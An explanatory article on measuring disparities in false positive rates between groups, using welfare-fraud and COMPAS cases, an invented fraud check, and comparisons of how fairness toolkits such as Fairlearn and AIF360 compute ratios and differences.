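# Comparing false positive rates between groups: ratios, the four-fifths threshold and their limits

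## False positives, groups and base rates

A false positive is a wrong alarm, as when a spam filter bins a genuine email, a medical test finds a disease the patient does not have, or a fraud detector flags an honest claimant. The false positive rate is the number of these errors divided by the number of cases the system should have left alone. The calculation is simple, but it is easy to divide by the wrong number. When a system sorts people, an auditor can compute the rate separately for women and men, citizens and foreigners, or any other groups in the records, and compare the results. Auditors now widely use this comparison to test automated decisions for bias.

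Most of these systems are classifiers, programs that sort each case into one of two classes. They usually turn the data about a person into a score, often an estimated probability that something is true of them, and flag everyone whose score is at or above a cut-off. Amsterdam tested a classifier that computed a risk score for welfare applications from 15 pieces of information. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a classifier to estimate the probability of fraud in requests for advances, early payments to people who have just claimed the benefit Universal Credit. High-risk requests go to an employee, who approves or declines them without seeing the risk rating, according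 to *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's official record of the system.

The scores alone do not determine where the cut-off should be, so somebody has to choose it. A lower cut-off catches more fraud but also sends more honest people to investigators.

### The four outcomes and the rates

A person either has the property a classifier looks for or does not, whatever the classifier decides. Combining the decision with the truth gives four possible outcomes, which statisticians arrange in a table called a confusion matrix. "Positive" means only that the person has the property, not that the property is good.

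| | Actual positive (fraudulent claim) | Actual negative (honest claim) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| Not flagged | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

Five rates come out of these four counts:

- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of actual negatives whom the classifier flags: FP / (FP + TN).
- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of actual positives whom it flags: TP / (TP + FN).
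- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who are actual positives: TP / (TP + FP).
- The selection rate is the share of the whole group that gets a flag, rightly or wrongly: (TP + FP) / everyone.
- The base rate is the share of the group who are actual positives: (TP + FN) / everyone. It describes the group and does not depend on the classifier.

The false positive rate (FPR) is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by the number of actual negatives, not by the number flagged or the size of the whole group. People often misread a 5% FPR for a fraud detector as meaning that 5% of the people it flags are innocent. Suppose the detector checks 10,000 claimants, 100 of whom are cheating, and catches all 100. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 honest claimants, which is 495 people, so about 83% of the people it flags are innocent.

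A recent British case shows that most flags can be wrong even when the FPR is very low. In 2025 the tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), used airline travel records to look for people who had moved abroad and were still drawing Child Benefit. The flags came from matching records, not from machine learning, but the arithmetic is the same. HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries in the first rollout, against about 6.9 million families who receive the benefit, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). By April 2026 it had confirmed 59% of those claims as eligible, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*. That comes to roughly 14,000 claims. (The auditors' headline count, of eligible claimants who lost payments without warning, is lower, at over 8,000.) Nearly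 all of the 6.9 million families must be actual negatives, since HMRC puts fraud and error at 2.0% of spending on the benefit. The FPR was therefore around 0.2%, so an eligible family had about one chance in 500 of being flagged.

Dividing false positives by the size of the whole group is a subtler mistake, because the result often looks like an FPR. *Bias and Fairness*, a textbook chapter by Rodolfa, Saleiro and Ghani, shows the difference with a deliberately extreme example. Group A has 1,000 people. It has 100 people in jail, 10 of them wrongly, and the 900 who are free are all guilty. Group B has 3,000 people. It has 300 people in jail, 30 of them wrongly, and the 2,700 who are free are all innocent. In both groups, 1% of all members are wrongly in jail and 10% of prisoners are innocent. But all 10 innocent people in group A are in jail, an FPR of 100%, compared with 30 of the 2,730 innocent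 people in group B, or 1.1%.

Real data can split in the same way. For Amsterdam's original model, Lighthouse Reports obtained the four counts for applicants with and without Dutch nationality and calculated several measures from them.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of everyone (selection rate) | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone | 13.70% | 17.68% |
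| Wrongly flagged, out of actual negatives (FPR) | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged (1 − PPV) | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The last three rows have the same numerator, the number of people wrongly flagged in each group. Among applicants who had done nothing to warrant an investigation, the non-Dutch were far more likely to face one. But among the people the model flagged, the Dutch were more often flagged in error. Dividing the second row by the third gives the share of actual negatives in each group, about 53% of the Dutch and 40% of the non-Dutch, so the base rates were about 47% and 60%.

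Computing an FPR requires knowing the truth about people whom nobody investigated, and agencies often lack that knowledge. That may be one reason why DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment covering April 2024 to March 2025, compares selection rates and PPVs across groups instead. The model referred requests from non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as requests from UK nationals, and staff then refused the referred requests about equally often in both groups (a relative likelihood of 0.97, not significantly different from 1). Staff also review a random sample of low-risk requests to look for fraud that the model missed. But the published comparison does not show how likely the model was to refer an honest non-UK national.

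Even where the true outcome seems known, it is usually somebody's judgment. DWP counts a referral as correct if a member of staff refused the payment. Amsterdam's model learned from past cases that staff had labelled "investigation-worthy", and the city admitted that the label was open to interpretation. If reviewers are harsher on one group, some of its honest members are recorded as true positives, and the group's measured FPR is too low. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that where nobody can measure the innocent population well, it may be more practical to divide the number of wrong flags by the size of the whole group, even though that measures something different.

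### When a flag is a burden and when it is a benefit

None of these rates measures harm by itself, because a false positive hurts someone only if the flag leads to something unpleasant. In a fraud check it generally does. Amsterdam's investigators could demand an applicant's bank statements, summon them to meetings and visit them at home. The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's register of algorithms concedes that staff sometimes investigate people who are entitled to help, and that this can be "annoying". GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, published an account in which a person whom the Danish authorities had investigated for benefit fraud told Amnesty International it was like "sitting at the end of the gun".

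One of the worst known cases is the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, in which an algorithm flagged non-Dutch nationals as possible fraudsters more often than Dutch ones. According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), some of the people affected suffered mental health problems and strains that ended in divorce. A civil servant reviewed each flagged case by hand but had no information about why the system had scored it as high-risk.

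At the mild end, a legitimate request that DWP's model flags takes a median of one day longer to pay. HMRC's travel-data flag fell between the mild and severe ends, since it stopped payments at once, and claimants who had travelled within the European Economic Area received a 14-page letter with over 70 questions. An FPR of 10% would mean something quite different in each programme, because the rate measures how often legitimate cases are flagged but not how a wrong flag affects the person.

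When a classifier flags families to receive a food subsidy, a false positive gives the subsidy to a family that could have managed without it. The programme loses some money, but the family has no complaint. A false negative denies the subsidy to a family that needed it, and that family does have a complaint. For this reason Rodolfa and colleagues advise auditors to look at false positives when an intervention is punitive and at false negatives when it is assistive. Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit for measuring disparities between groups, takes the same approach to job screening. Its *Performing a Fairness Assessment* measures harm by the share of qualified candidates whom the screen rejects.

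The same difference in FPR can therefore be unfair to either group, depending on what a positive result means. If one group's FPR is double another's, its honest members have a grievance in a fraud check, but in a scholarship scheme its unqualified members are being favoured and any grievance belongs to the other group. Many programmes fall between the two. For example, wrongly denying bail jails someone who should have gone home, while wrongly granting it can put others at risk.

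The online chapter *Group Fairness Metrics* brings out a further choice about which flags count as harmful. Comparing selection rates treats every flag as a burden, whether or not the person deserved it, while comparing FPRs treats only mistaken flags as harmful. Someone who thinks a fraud investigation is an ordeal even for the guilty, or that heavy scrutiny damages a neighbourhood whatever the outcome, has reason to compare selection rates as well.

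### An invented fraud check

Suppose an agency uses a classifier to score 2,000 benefit claims for the risk of fraud, 1,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B. The classifier gives only three scores: 10%, 40% and 70%. The scores are calibrated in both groups, so, for example, exactly 40% of the people scored at 40% in each group turn out to be cheating. The agency flags everyone scored at 40% or above for a fraud check.

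The groups differ only in how many people have each score. Multiplying the number of people at each score by that score gives the number of fraudulent claimants, and the rest are honest.

| Score | Flagged? | A: people | A: fraudulent | A: honest | B: people | B: fraudulent | B: honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No | 700 | 70 | 630 | 400 | 40 | 360 |
| 40% | Yes | 200 | 80 | 120 | 300 | 120 | 180 |
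| 70% | Yes | 100 | 70 | 30 | 300 | 210 | 90 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 220 | 780 | 1,000 | 370 | 630 |

The flagged people are in the 40% and 70% rows. In group A, these rows contain 80 + 70 = 150 fraudulent claimants and 120 + 30 = 150 honest ones. In group B, they contain 120 + 210 = 330 fraudulent claimants and 180 + 90 = 270 honest ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 150 | 330 |
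| False positives | 150 | 270 |
| False negatives | 70 | 40 |
| True negatives | 630 | 360 |
| Base rate | 22.0% | 37.0% |
| Selection rate | 30.0% | 60.0% |
| TPR | 68.2% | 89.2% |
| PPV | 50.0% | 55.0% |
| FPR | 19.2% | 42.9% |

The invented base rates are much higher than real ones, which keeps the counts large and the sums easy to check. In October 2026 a British minister put benefit fraud at 2.2% in a written answer, UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), and said that DWP does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. The set-up is still plausible, because a month later DWP was testing an AI model to help choose which Universal Credit claims to review, with staff making all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

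As in Amsterdam, which group comes off worse depends on the measure. A flag is slightly more reliable in group B, where 55% of flagged people are cheating, compared with 50% in group A. The agency applies the same cut-off to everyone, and a score of 40% means the same thing in both groups. But an honest person has a 42.9% chance of a fraud check in group B, compared with 19.2% in group A.

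## How fairness toolkits compute and compare the rates

With only two groups, as in the invented fraud check, an auditor can compare the false positive rates by eye. An agency that monitors a dozen groups every week will probably want a single number for the gap. Several free software libraries compute one, but they do not all compute the same one. Two well-known libraries each have a function called `false_positive_rate_ratio`, and on the fraud check data one returns 0.449 and the other 2.23.

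### Fairlearn, step by step

Fairlearn's core object, `MetricFrame`, calculates a rate separately for each group. The auditor chooses the rate and supplies three columns with one entry per person. The true labels (`y_true`) record whether each claimant was cheating. The predictions (`y_pred`) record whether the classifier flagged the claimant, so the agency must apply its cut-off to the scores first. The sensitive features give each person's group.

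If the labels are 0 and 1, Fairlearn treats 1 as the positive label. For labels such as "fraud" and "honest", the auditor has to specify which is positive. Suppose the agency's records use 1 for "claim in order" and 0 for "fraud". The function will run without an error, but it will compute the share of cheats the classifier missed, which is 31.8% in group A and 10.8% in group B. Group A would then appear to have the higher false positive rate.

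With the labels the right way round, `MetricFrame` gives these results for the fraud check:

| Request | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `overall` | FPR for everyone together | 0.298 |
| `by_group` | FPR for each group | A 0.192, B 0.429 |
| `group_min()` | Lowest group FPR | 0.192 |
| `group_max()` | Highest group FPR | 0.429 |
| `difference()` | Highest minus lowest | 0.236 |
| `ratio()` | Lowest divided by highest | 0.449 |

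The overall false positive rate comes from 420 wrongly flagged people among 1,410 honest ones. The ratio always lies between 0 and 1, where 1 means parity, and the difference is never negative. Swapping the names of the two groups would not change either value.

### Comparing groups with each other or with everyone

By default, Fairlearn's `difference()` and `ratio()` compare the highest group rate with the lowest (`between_groups`). The `to_overall` setting instead compares every group with the overall rate and returns the largest difference or the smallest ratio. It suits an auditor who wants to know how far any group's rate is from the rate for all honest claimants.

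Fairlearn divides the smaller rate by the larger so that no ratio exceeds 1. Group A's rate of 19.2% is 0.646 of the overall 29.8%, and the overall rate is 0.695 of group B's 42.9%. Fairlearn reports the lower value, 0.646, as the ratio to overall. Group A is 10.6 percentage points below the overall rate and group B is 13.1 points above it, so Fairlearn reports the larger gap, 0.131, as the difference. The ratio comes from group A and the difference from group B, but the output does not name either group.

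The overall rate also depends on how many honest people each group has. If group B had 100 claimants instead of 1,000, with the same mix of scores, its FPR would still be 42.9% and the ratio between the groups would still be 0.449. But most honest claimants would then be in group A, so the overall rate would fall to 21.0% and the ratio to overall would fall from 0.646 to 0.490.

Comparing each group with the overall rate is more lenient than comparing the groups with each other. The overall rate lies between the lowest and highest group rates, so the ratio to overall can't be smaller than the ratio between groups. For example, two groups with FPRs of 16% and 25% have a ratio of 0.64. If the overall rate is 20%, the ratio to overall is 0.8 for both groups (16/20 and 20/25). An agency with a parity threshold (the value a disparity measure must clear to count as acceptable) of 0.8 would reject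 this classifier using the ratio between groups but could accept it using the ratio to overall. A published ratio is therefore hard to interpret unless the auditor also says which setting produced it.

### Ready-made functions and equalized odds

An auditor who wants only the final number can call a ready-made function instead of building a `MetricFrame`. Fairlearn's *Defining custom fairness metrics* explains that the names of these functions combine a rate with a comparison. `false_positive_rate_ratio` takes the same three columns, builds the `MetricFrame` internally and returns 0.449, and `false_positive_rate_difference` returns 0.236. Such functions are useful for automatic tuning, in which a program repeatedly adjusts a classifier to improve a single number.

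Another function, `equalized_odds_ratio`, measures equalized odds, which requires both the TPR and the FPR to be equal across groups. It calculates a ratio for each rate and returns the smaller. In the fraud check the TPR ratio is 0.764 (68.2% divided by 89.2%) and the FPR ratio is 0.449, so the function returns 0.449. It would return the same number for a classifier with equal FPRs and a TPR ratio of 0.449, so an auditor cannot tell from the result alone whether the groups differ in how often honest people are wrongly flagged.

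Fairlearn's guide to fairness assessment describes the function as using the false positive rate and the false negative rate (the share of actual positives whom the classifier misses), but the example just below that description uses the TPR instead of the false negative rate. The current reference page for the function matches the example, and Fairlearn returns the smaller of the TPR ratio and the FPR ratio. If the function used false negative rates, which are 31.8% and 10.8% in the fraud check, it would return 0.340 instead of 0.449.

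An early version of Fairlearn's reference had a related mistake in its entry for the difference, which named the false negative rate beside the formula for the false positive rate. Anyone who followed the words would have left out the FPR and compared the TPR gap with itself. The false negative rate is 100% minus the TPR, so the gap between two groups is the same size for both (21.0 points in the fraud check).

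Fairlearn 0.11.0 added a setting called `agg`, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of fairlearn*. It lets the auditor take the mean of the two ratios instead of the smaller one, which gives 0.607 for the fraud check. The developers had debated this on GitHub in *ENH added agg argument to equalized odds difference and ratio*, where one reviewer objected that a very low FPR could "make up" for a very high false negative rate. The reviewer generally advised computing the two rates separately, which seems better when a wrong accusation and a missed fraud harm different people.

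AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), a toolkit from IBM, has a function called `average_odds_difference` that subtracts one group's false positive and true positive rates from the other's and averages the two differences, keeping their signs. Suppose a classifier flags honest members of one group 10 percentage points more often than honest members of the other, and catches the first group's cheats 10 points less often. The classifier is less accurate for the first group in both respects, yet the function returns 0, the value for parity. A separate function, `average_abs_odds_difference`, averages the absolute differences and returns 0.10.

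### The same data in other toolkits

Fairlearn does not require the auditor to specify which group might be at a disadvantage. Most other toolkits require the auditor to choose a reference group, and they differ in whether that group's rate is the numerator or the denominator of the ratio.

AIF360's function, also called `false_positive_rate_ratio`, divides the FPR of the group labelled "unprivileged" by that of the group labelled "privileged". If the auditor names group A as privileged, the result is 2.23. *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018) describes a toolkit of the same name that divides every group's FPR by that of a reference group. With group A as the reference, A gets 1 and B gets 2.23. The R package "fairness" works in the same way, and R Documentation's *False Positive Rate parity* describes values below 1 as better for the group concerned.

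SolasAI's *solas_disparity.false_positive_rate* divides the reference group's rate by that of the "protected" group, the one the auditor is worried about, rather than the reverse. Holistic AI's *holisticai.bias.metrics.false_positive_rate_diff* subtracts the rate of the second group the auditor enters from that of the first.

The table shows what each toolkit returns for the fraud check when group A is the privileged, reference or first-entered group.

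| Toolkit | Calculation | Result | Sign that honest people in group B fare worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn | Lowest ÷ highest | 0.449 | None: the result does not identify the group |
| AIF360 | Unprivileged ÷ privileged | 2.23 | Above 1 |
| Saleiro and colleagues (Aequitas) | Each group ÷ reference group | A 1, B 2.23 | B above 1 |
| R Documentation ("fairness") | Each group ÷ reference group | A 1, B 2.23 | B above 1 |
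| SolasAI | Reference ÷ protected | 0.449 | Below 1 |
| Holistic AI | First group − second group | −0.236 | Below 0 |

A check written for one of these conventions can miss a large disparity under another. A monitoring program that raises an alarm when the ratio drops below 0.8 would catch Fairlearn's 0.449 but not AIF360's 2.23, although both describe the same claimants. With AIF360's ratio, it would raise no alarm even if the classifier wrongly flagged group B ten times as often as group A. A program that raises an alarm only when the ratio exceeds 1.25 would miss SolasAI's 0.449.

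There are two simple ways to avoid this. Saleiro and colleagues accept a disparity only if it lies between a chosen value and its inverse, such as 0.8 and 1.25, so a large enough gap in either direction fails. The other way is to take the smaller of the ratio and its inverse, as AIF360 advises for anyone using a ratio as a score to maximise. That turns 2.23 back into 0.449, but the result no longer shows which group has the higher rate.

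If the classifier wrongly flags nobody in the privileged group, AIF360's ratio has a denominator of zero. By default, its general-purpose ratio function then issues a warning and returns 0. It also returns 0 when only the unprivileged group has no wrong flags, so someone who misses the warning could think the privileged group has the higher false positive rate when it has the lower one.

The direction of the ratio also depends on whether a positive decision favours the person. In AIF360 a false positive is a person whose true label is "unfavourable" and whose predicted label is "favourable". That fits a loan, but in a fraud check most people would call "not flagged" the favourable result. If an auditor codes the data that way, AIF360 counts people who committed fraud but were not flagged as false positives, and its `false_positive_rate_ratio` is 0.340. The ratio for honest people who were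 flagged, 2.23, appears as `false_negative_rate_ratio`.

Holistic AI makes a similar assumption in its guidance, which treats a negative difference as bias against the first group. In an example from its documentation, the classifier wrongly flags nobody in the first group and every actual negative in the second. The function returns −1.0, which under that guidance is the most extreme possible bias against the first group. This interpretation makes sense when a positive prediction is a benefit, such as a scholarship, but it is backwards for fraud checks, where the −0.236 in the table would wrongly suggest bias against group A.

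SolasAI's documented conditions for a "practically significant" gap appear to be backwards. According to its page, the gap must be statistically significant, with a ratio above one threshold and a difference below another. But the ratio has the reference group's rate on top, so a gap that harms the protected group makes the ratio smaller and the difference larger. The page also mentions the TPR where it must mean the FPR. These may be only documentation errors, but a user would be wise to test the function on data with a known answer before relying on its results.

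A default setting can also change the result. The R package accepts either decisions or probabilities, and it converts probabilities to decisions with a cut-off of 0.5 unless the user sets another. The agency in the example flags people scored at 40% or higher. With the default cut-off, only those scored at 70% would count as flagged, the FPRs would be 3.8% and 14.3%, and group B's ratio would be 3.71 instead of 2.23. The audit would then report rates for a cut-off the agency does not use, even though the code was correct.

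### Choosing the reference group

Saleiro and colleagues list three ways to choose a reference group: the largest group, the group with the lowest rate, or a historically favoured group, such as white people in an American audit. Changing the reference only inverts the ratio when there are two groups, but it can change which groups pass when there are three or more.

Suppose three groups have FPRs of 10%, 12% and 14%, and the auditor accepts disparities from 0.8 to 1.25.

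| Reference group | 10% group | 12% group | 14% group | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest (say, the 12% group) | 0.83 | 1 | 1.17 | All pass |
| Lowest rate (the 10% group) | 1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | The 14% group fails |
| Historically favoured (say, the 14% group) | 0.71 | 0.86 | 1 | The 10% group fails |

Every row uses the same classifier. In the bottom row, the group whose honest members are least likely to be flagged fails, because the band also counts a rate well below the reference as a disparity. Fairlearn's ratio for these groups is 0.71 regardless of the auditor's views on history or size, so the auditor has one less way to choose a comparison that gives a good result. But it treats a gap between two small groups exactly like a gap between a small group and the majority.

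An advantage of using the historically favoured group as the reference is that the auditor can choose it before seeing any data, whereas the group with the lowest rate may change each time the auditor runs the test. The R package's documentation shows how freely the reference group can be chosen. Its two examples use the same data on criminal defendants, but the reference group is Caucasian in one and Hispanic in the other.

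### Several groups and overlapping groups

Nationality, ethnicity and age all produce more than two groups, and toolkits handle these differently. Fairlearn computes every group's rate, then uses only the highest and lowest to calculate the ratio. Adding another group can therefore lower the ratio but never raise it.

AIF360's general-purpose ratio function merges everyone outside the privileged group into one unprivileged group, which can hide a serious disparity. Suppose the privileged group has an FPR of 10%, a second group has 2,000 honest people and an FPR of 8%, and a third has 500 honest people and an FPR of 20%. Together, the second and third groups have 260 wrong flags among 2,500 honest people, or 10.4%. The merged ratio is 1.04, close to parity, although honest people in the third group are twice as likely to be flagged as those in the privileged group. Fairlearn would return 0.4,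 the lowest group rate divided by the highest.

Age and skin tone vary continuously, so someone has to divide them into bands before comparing rates. The R package can do this when given a list of cut points or a number of intervals. In Fairlearn the auditor does it beforehand, and its guide warns that the choice of bands could obscure a problem. For example, if a classifier treats people over 75 badly, a single band for everyone over 50 will dilute the effect.

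People also belong to several groups at once. If the auditor supplies two sensitive features, Fairlearn's *Intersecting Groups* explains, `MetricFrame` computes a rate for each combination. Suppose the honest claimants in the fraud check divide equally between women and men in each group, and the 420 wrong flags fall like this:

| | Honest people | Wrongly flagged | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women in group A | 390 | 30 | 7.7% |
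| Men in group A | 390 | 120 | 30.8% |
| Women in group B | 315 | 180 | 57.1% |
| Men in group B | 315 | 90 | 28.6% |

An audit by sex alone finds no disparity, since the classifier wrongly flags 210 of 705 women and 210 of 705 men, a ratio of 1. An audit by group alone gives 0.449, as before. For the four combinations of sex and group, the ratio is 0.135, because women in group B are more than seven times as likely to be wrongly flagged as women in group A. Combining features can never raise the ratio, because a group's FPR is an average of its subgroups' rates, so at least one subgroup's rate is at or above that average and another's is at or below it.

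Fairlearn's *Metrics with Multiple Features* shows the same effect for selection rates, using census data as a stand-in for loan applications. The ratio gets worse when the audit combines race with sex, and the widest gap is between white men and Black women. Combined groups soon become small, and chance affects small groups more, so Fairlearn recommends reporting the number of people in each one. For a combination with no members, Fairlearn returns "not a number".

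An auditor may also think that some differences between groups are legitimate. Fairlearn handles these through "control features". If income band is a control feature in a lending audit, `ratio()` returns a separate result for each band, comparing only people with similar incomes. The toolkit's guide urges caution because past discrimination may have affected people's incomes, in which case controlling for income could hide part of the unfairness the auditor is trying to measure.

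### What one number leaves out

Metrics with Multiple Features justifies summarizing the groups' rates in a single number for uses such as a high-level dashboard, where showing every group's rate would be too much. A single number is reasonable for spotting a problem, but it leaves out information needed to fix it.

Fairlearn's ratio does not show which group is worse off. For Amsterdam's original model, the ratio between the Dutch and non-Dutch false positive rates is 0.589, and it would be the same if the two rates were swapped. An auditor has to look at `by_group` to find out which group the model was harming.

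The ratio also leaves out the number of people affected. The agency in the fraud check wrongly flags 420 people. An agency ten times the size, with the same mix of scores, would wrongly flag 4,200 and have the same ratio, 0.449.

With three or more groups, the ratio between the highest and lowest rates also leaves out the groups in between. Suppose the fraud check has a third group, C, with 1,000 claimants. If C's scores have the same mix as group A's, the agency wrongly flags 570 people in total, and the higher rate applies to 630 honest people. If they have the same mix as group B's, it wrongly flags 690, and the higher rate applies to 1,260 honest people. The ratio is 0.449 in both cases. The ratio to overall falls from 0.607 to 0.569, but an auditor who saw only those two figures could not tell that the higher rate now applied to an extra group.

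## Ratio or difference

Suppose the agency in the fraud check decides it is investigating too many honest people and raises its cut-off from 40% to 70%. It now flags only the claimants with the highest score.

| | Cut-off 40% | Cut-off 70% |
|---|---|---|
| FPR, group A | 19.2% | 3.8% |
| FPR, group B | 42.9% | 14.3% |
| FPR difference | 23.6 points | 10.4 points |
| FPR ratio | 0.449 | 0.269 |
| Honest people flagged | 420 | 120 |
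| Fraudulent claimants caught | 480 of 590 | 280 of 590 |

The difference between the two groups' false positive rates has more than halved, but the ratio has grown. An honest person in group B used to be 2.2 times as likely to face a check as one in group A, and is now 3.7 times as likely. The difference shrank because group B's rate fell by more percentage points than group A's (28.6 against 15.4), while the ratio grew because group B's rate fell by a smaller proportion (67% against 80%).

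The difference can also shrink while the ratio worsens in real data. COMPAS is a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and officials in Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) reports that 44.9% of Black defendants who did not reoffend within two years had scored "medium" or "high", compared with 23.5% of white defendants. When the journalists counted only "high" scores as a flag, the rates were 16% and 5%. The difference roughly halved, from 21 points to 11, while the ratio worsened from 0.52 to about 0.3.

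### How the two measures are related

Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, worked out how the two measures constrain each other. They first subtract the ratio from 1, so that 0 means parity on both scales. A ratio of 0.449 becomes a "ratio disparity" of 0.551. A line of algebra then connects the measures:

1 − lowest rate / highest rate = (highest rate − lowest rate) / highest rate

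The ratio disparity is therefore the difference divided by the larger rate. At the 40% cut-off that is 23.6 / 42.9 = 0.551, and at the 70% cut-off it is 10.4 / 14.3 = 0.731. Raising the cut-off reduced the difference by 56% but the larger rate by 67%, so the ratio disparity rose.

A limit on the ratio of two false positive rates also limits their difference. If the smaller rate is at least 0.8 times the larger, the rates differ by at most a fifth of the larger one. That is at most 20 points, since no rate can exceed 100%, and at most 2 points if the larger rate is 10%. A limit on the difference gives no such guarantee about the ratio. Rates of 0.1% and 2% are less than 2 points apart, yet their ratio is 0.05. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model that wrongly labels 2% of Black defendants and 1% of white defendants as future criminals. The rates differ by only one point, but the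 Black defendants are twice as likely to get the wrong label.

(They also write that a classifier within a given tolerance on the ratio scale is within any smaller tolerance on the difference scale. It should be any larger one. Rates of 40% and 50% have a ratio disparity of 0.2 and a difference of 0.1, which meets a difference limit of 0.2 but not one of 0.05.)

The same difference between two rates can correspond to very different ratios when the rates are close to zero. If both rates lie between 1% and 10% and differ by 2 points, the ratio could be anything from 0.33 to 0.8. If both lie between 85% and 94%, the same difference gives a ratio of about 0.98, so an auditor can convert one measure into the other with almost no error. False positive rates are usually nearer the low end, where the choice between ratio and difference matters.

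Yeh and colleagues studied pairs of groups and list this as a limitation, saying that the relationship between the highest-to-lowest versions of the measures needs further study. The identity still holds for those versions. For the three groups with rates of 10%, 12% and 14%, the difference is 4 points, and dividing it by the highest rate gives 4/14, or 0.286, which is 1 minus Fairlearn's ratio of 0.714.

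### The experiments behind a preference for the ratio

Yeh and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the ratio unless they have a specific reason not to. They were responding partly to habit, since five research teams that had recently published papers using one of the measures in training said they had chosen the difference only because earlier work did.

Their first experiment used logistic regression, a simple method that gives each piece of information a weight and turns the weighted total into a probability. For each setting they drew the weights at random 1.5 million times and measured the gap between groups for each model. One data set was the COMPAS records, divided into African-American and Caucasian defendants. The other, LIAR, contains statements labelled as lies or not, divided by whether the speaker was a Democrat or a Republican.

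When the models could use race or party as an input, their false positive rates covered nearly every possible combination, since a model could flag all of one group and none of the other. When the researchers removed those inputs and close substitutes for them, the differences stayed small, but the ratios still ranged from 0 to 1. A model could therefore satisfy a limit on the difference without anyone having tried to make it fair. For overall accuracy, which stayed between about 30% and 70%, the ratio and the difference were nearly interchangeable.

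This is a good argument against treating a small difference as proof of effort. The experiment shows which combinations of difference and ratio are possible, but it is weak evidence of how often a real classifier would have a small difference and a bad ratio, because nobody deploys models with random weights.

The second set of experiments involved training models to be fair. In one version, the training program minimized a weighted mix of prediction error and disparity, and the researchers tried 100 weightings with 100 random starts for each. Limiting the difference and limiting the ratio led to almost the same results. This follows from the identity, because the ratio penalty is the difference penalty with a different weight.

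In the other version they used the Seldonian Toolkit, software that trains a model to stay within a set limit with high confidence. They tried six limits, from 0.2 down to 0.025, with 1,000 runs each. On the COMPAS data, when the aim was equal false negative rates, models trained on the difference had a wide range of ratios, while those trained on the ratio stayed within a narrow range. This is the strongest practical evidence in the paper for preferring the ratio.

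The result for false positive rates supports training on the ratio less clearly. For a given difference, the models trained on the ratio had lower ratio disparities than those trained on the difference. Yeh and colleagues say this confirms that training on the ratio also forces the difference down. But by their own identity, a lower ratio disparity at the same difference means that the larger of the two groups' false positive rates is higher. Some of these models seem to have achieved a better ratio while wrongly flagging more people in the worse-off group.

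### Improving the ratio by flagging more people

This can happen in the fraud check. Suppose the agency keeps the 70% cut-off but also investigates a random 30% of everyone below it, similar to DWP's reviews of low-risk requests. The random checks would add 225 honest people from group A to the 30 already flagged, and 162 from group B to the 90 already flagged.

| | Cut-off 70% | Cut-off 70% plus random checks |
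|---|---|---|
| FPR, group A | 3.8% | 32.7% |
| FPR, group B | 14.3% | 40.0% |
| FPR difference | 10.4 points | 7.3 points |
| FPR ratio | 0.269 | 0.817 |
| Honest people flagged | 120 | 507 |

The ratio now meets a parity threshold of 0.8, although no honest person is better off and 387 more honest people face an investigation. The difference also improves, so it can mislead in the same way, but it changes much less. Anyone who tunes a classifier to raise the ratio should also monitor each group's false positive rate.

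A ratio limit of 0.8 allows a gap of up to a fifth of the larger rate, so it is stricter than a difference limit of 0.2, which allows a gap of up to 20 percentage points. An auditor can make the difference limit stricter by choosing a smaller number. When the larger rate is 10%, a difference limit of 2 points is exactly as strict as a ratio limit of 0.8.

Yeh and colleagues accept that some applications call for the difference, for instance when the law specifies it or when it makes the training problem mathematically easier to solve. A more general reason for caution is that a pair of false positive rates has more than one ratio.

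### Counting the people left alone

An auditor could instead report the true negative rate, the share of honest people the agency correctly leaves alone. It is 100% minus the false positive rate, so it contains no new information. At the 70% cut-off it is 96.2% in group A and 85.7% in group B. The lower rate divided by the higher is 0.891, well above a parity threshold of 0.8, while the same calculation for false positive rates gives 0.269, far below it.

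The two ratios also move in opposite directions when the cut-off is raised. The ratio for people left alone rose from 0.707 to 0.891, while the ratio for people flagged fell from 0.449 to 0.269. In the COMPAS data, the ratio for non-reoffenders correctly left unflagged is 0.72 under the broader definition of a flag and 0.88 under the narrower one. The difference between the rates avoids this problem because it is the same size for people flagged (3.8% and 14.3%) as for people left alone (96.2% and 85.7%).

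Users of SolasAI's *solas disparity* face this choice because the toolkit has separate functions for the false positive rate and the true negative rate. Its introductory example, which compares selection rates in a sample of American mortgages, shows how much the result can depend on the choice. In the sample, 78.4% of Hispanic borrowers got a low-priced loan, against 91.9% of non-Hispanic borrowers. The ratio is 0.853, and with a threshold of 0.8 the program reports no practically significant disparity. But 21.6% of Hispanic borrowers did not get a low-priced loan, compared with 8.1% of non-Hispanic borrowers, and the ratio of the smaller rate to the larger is 0.376.

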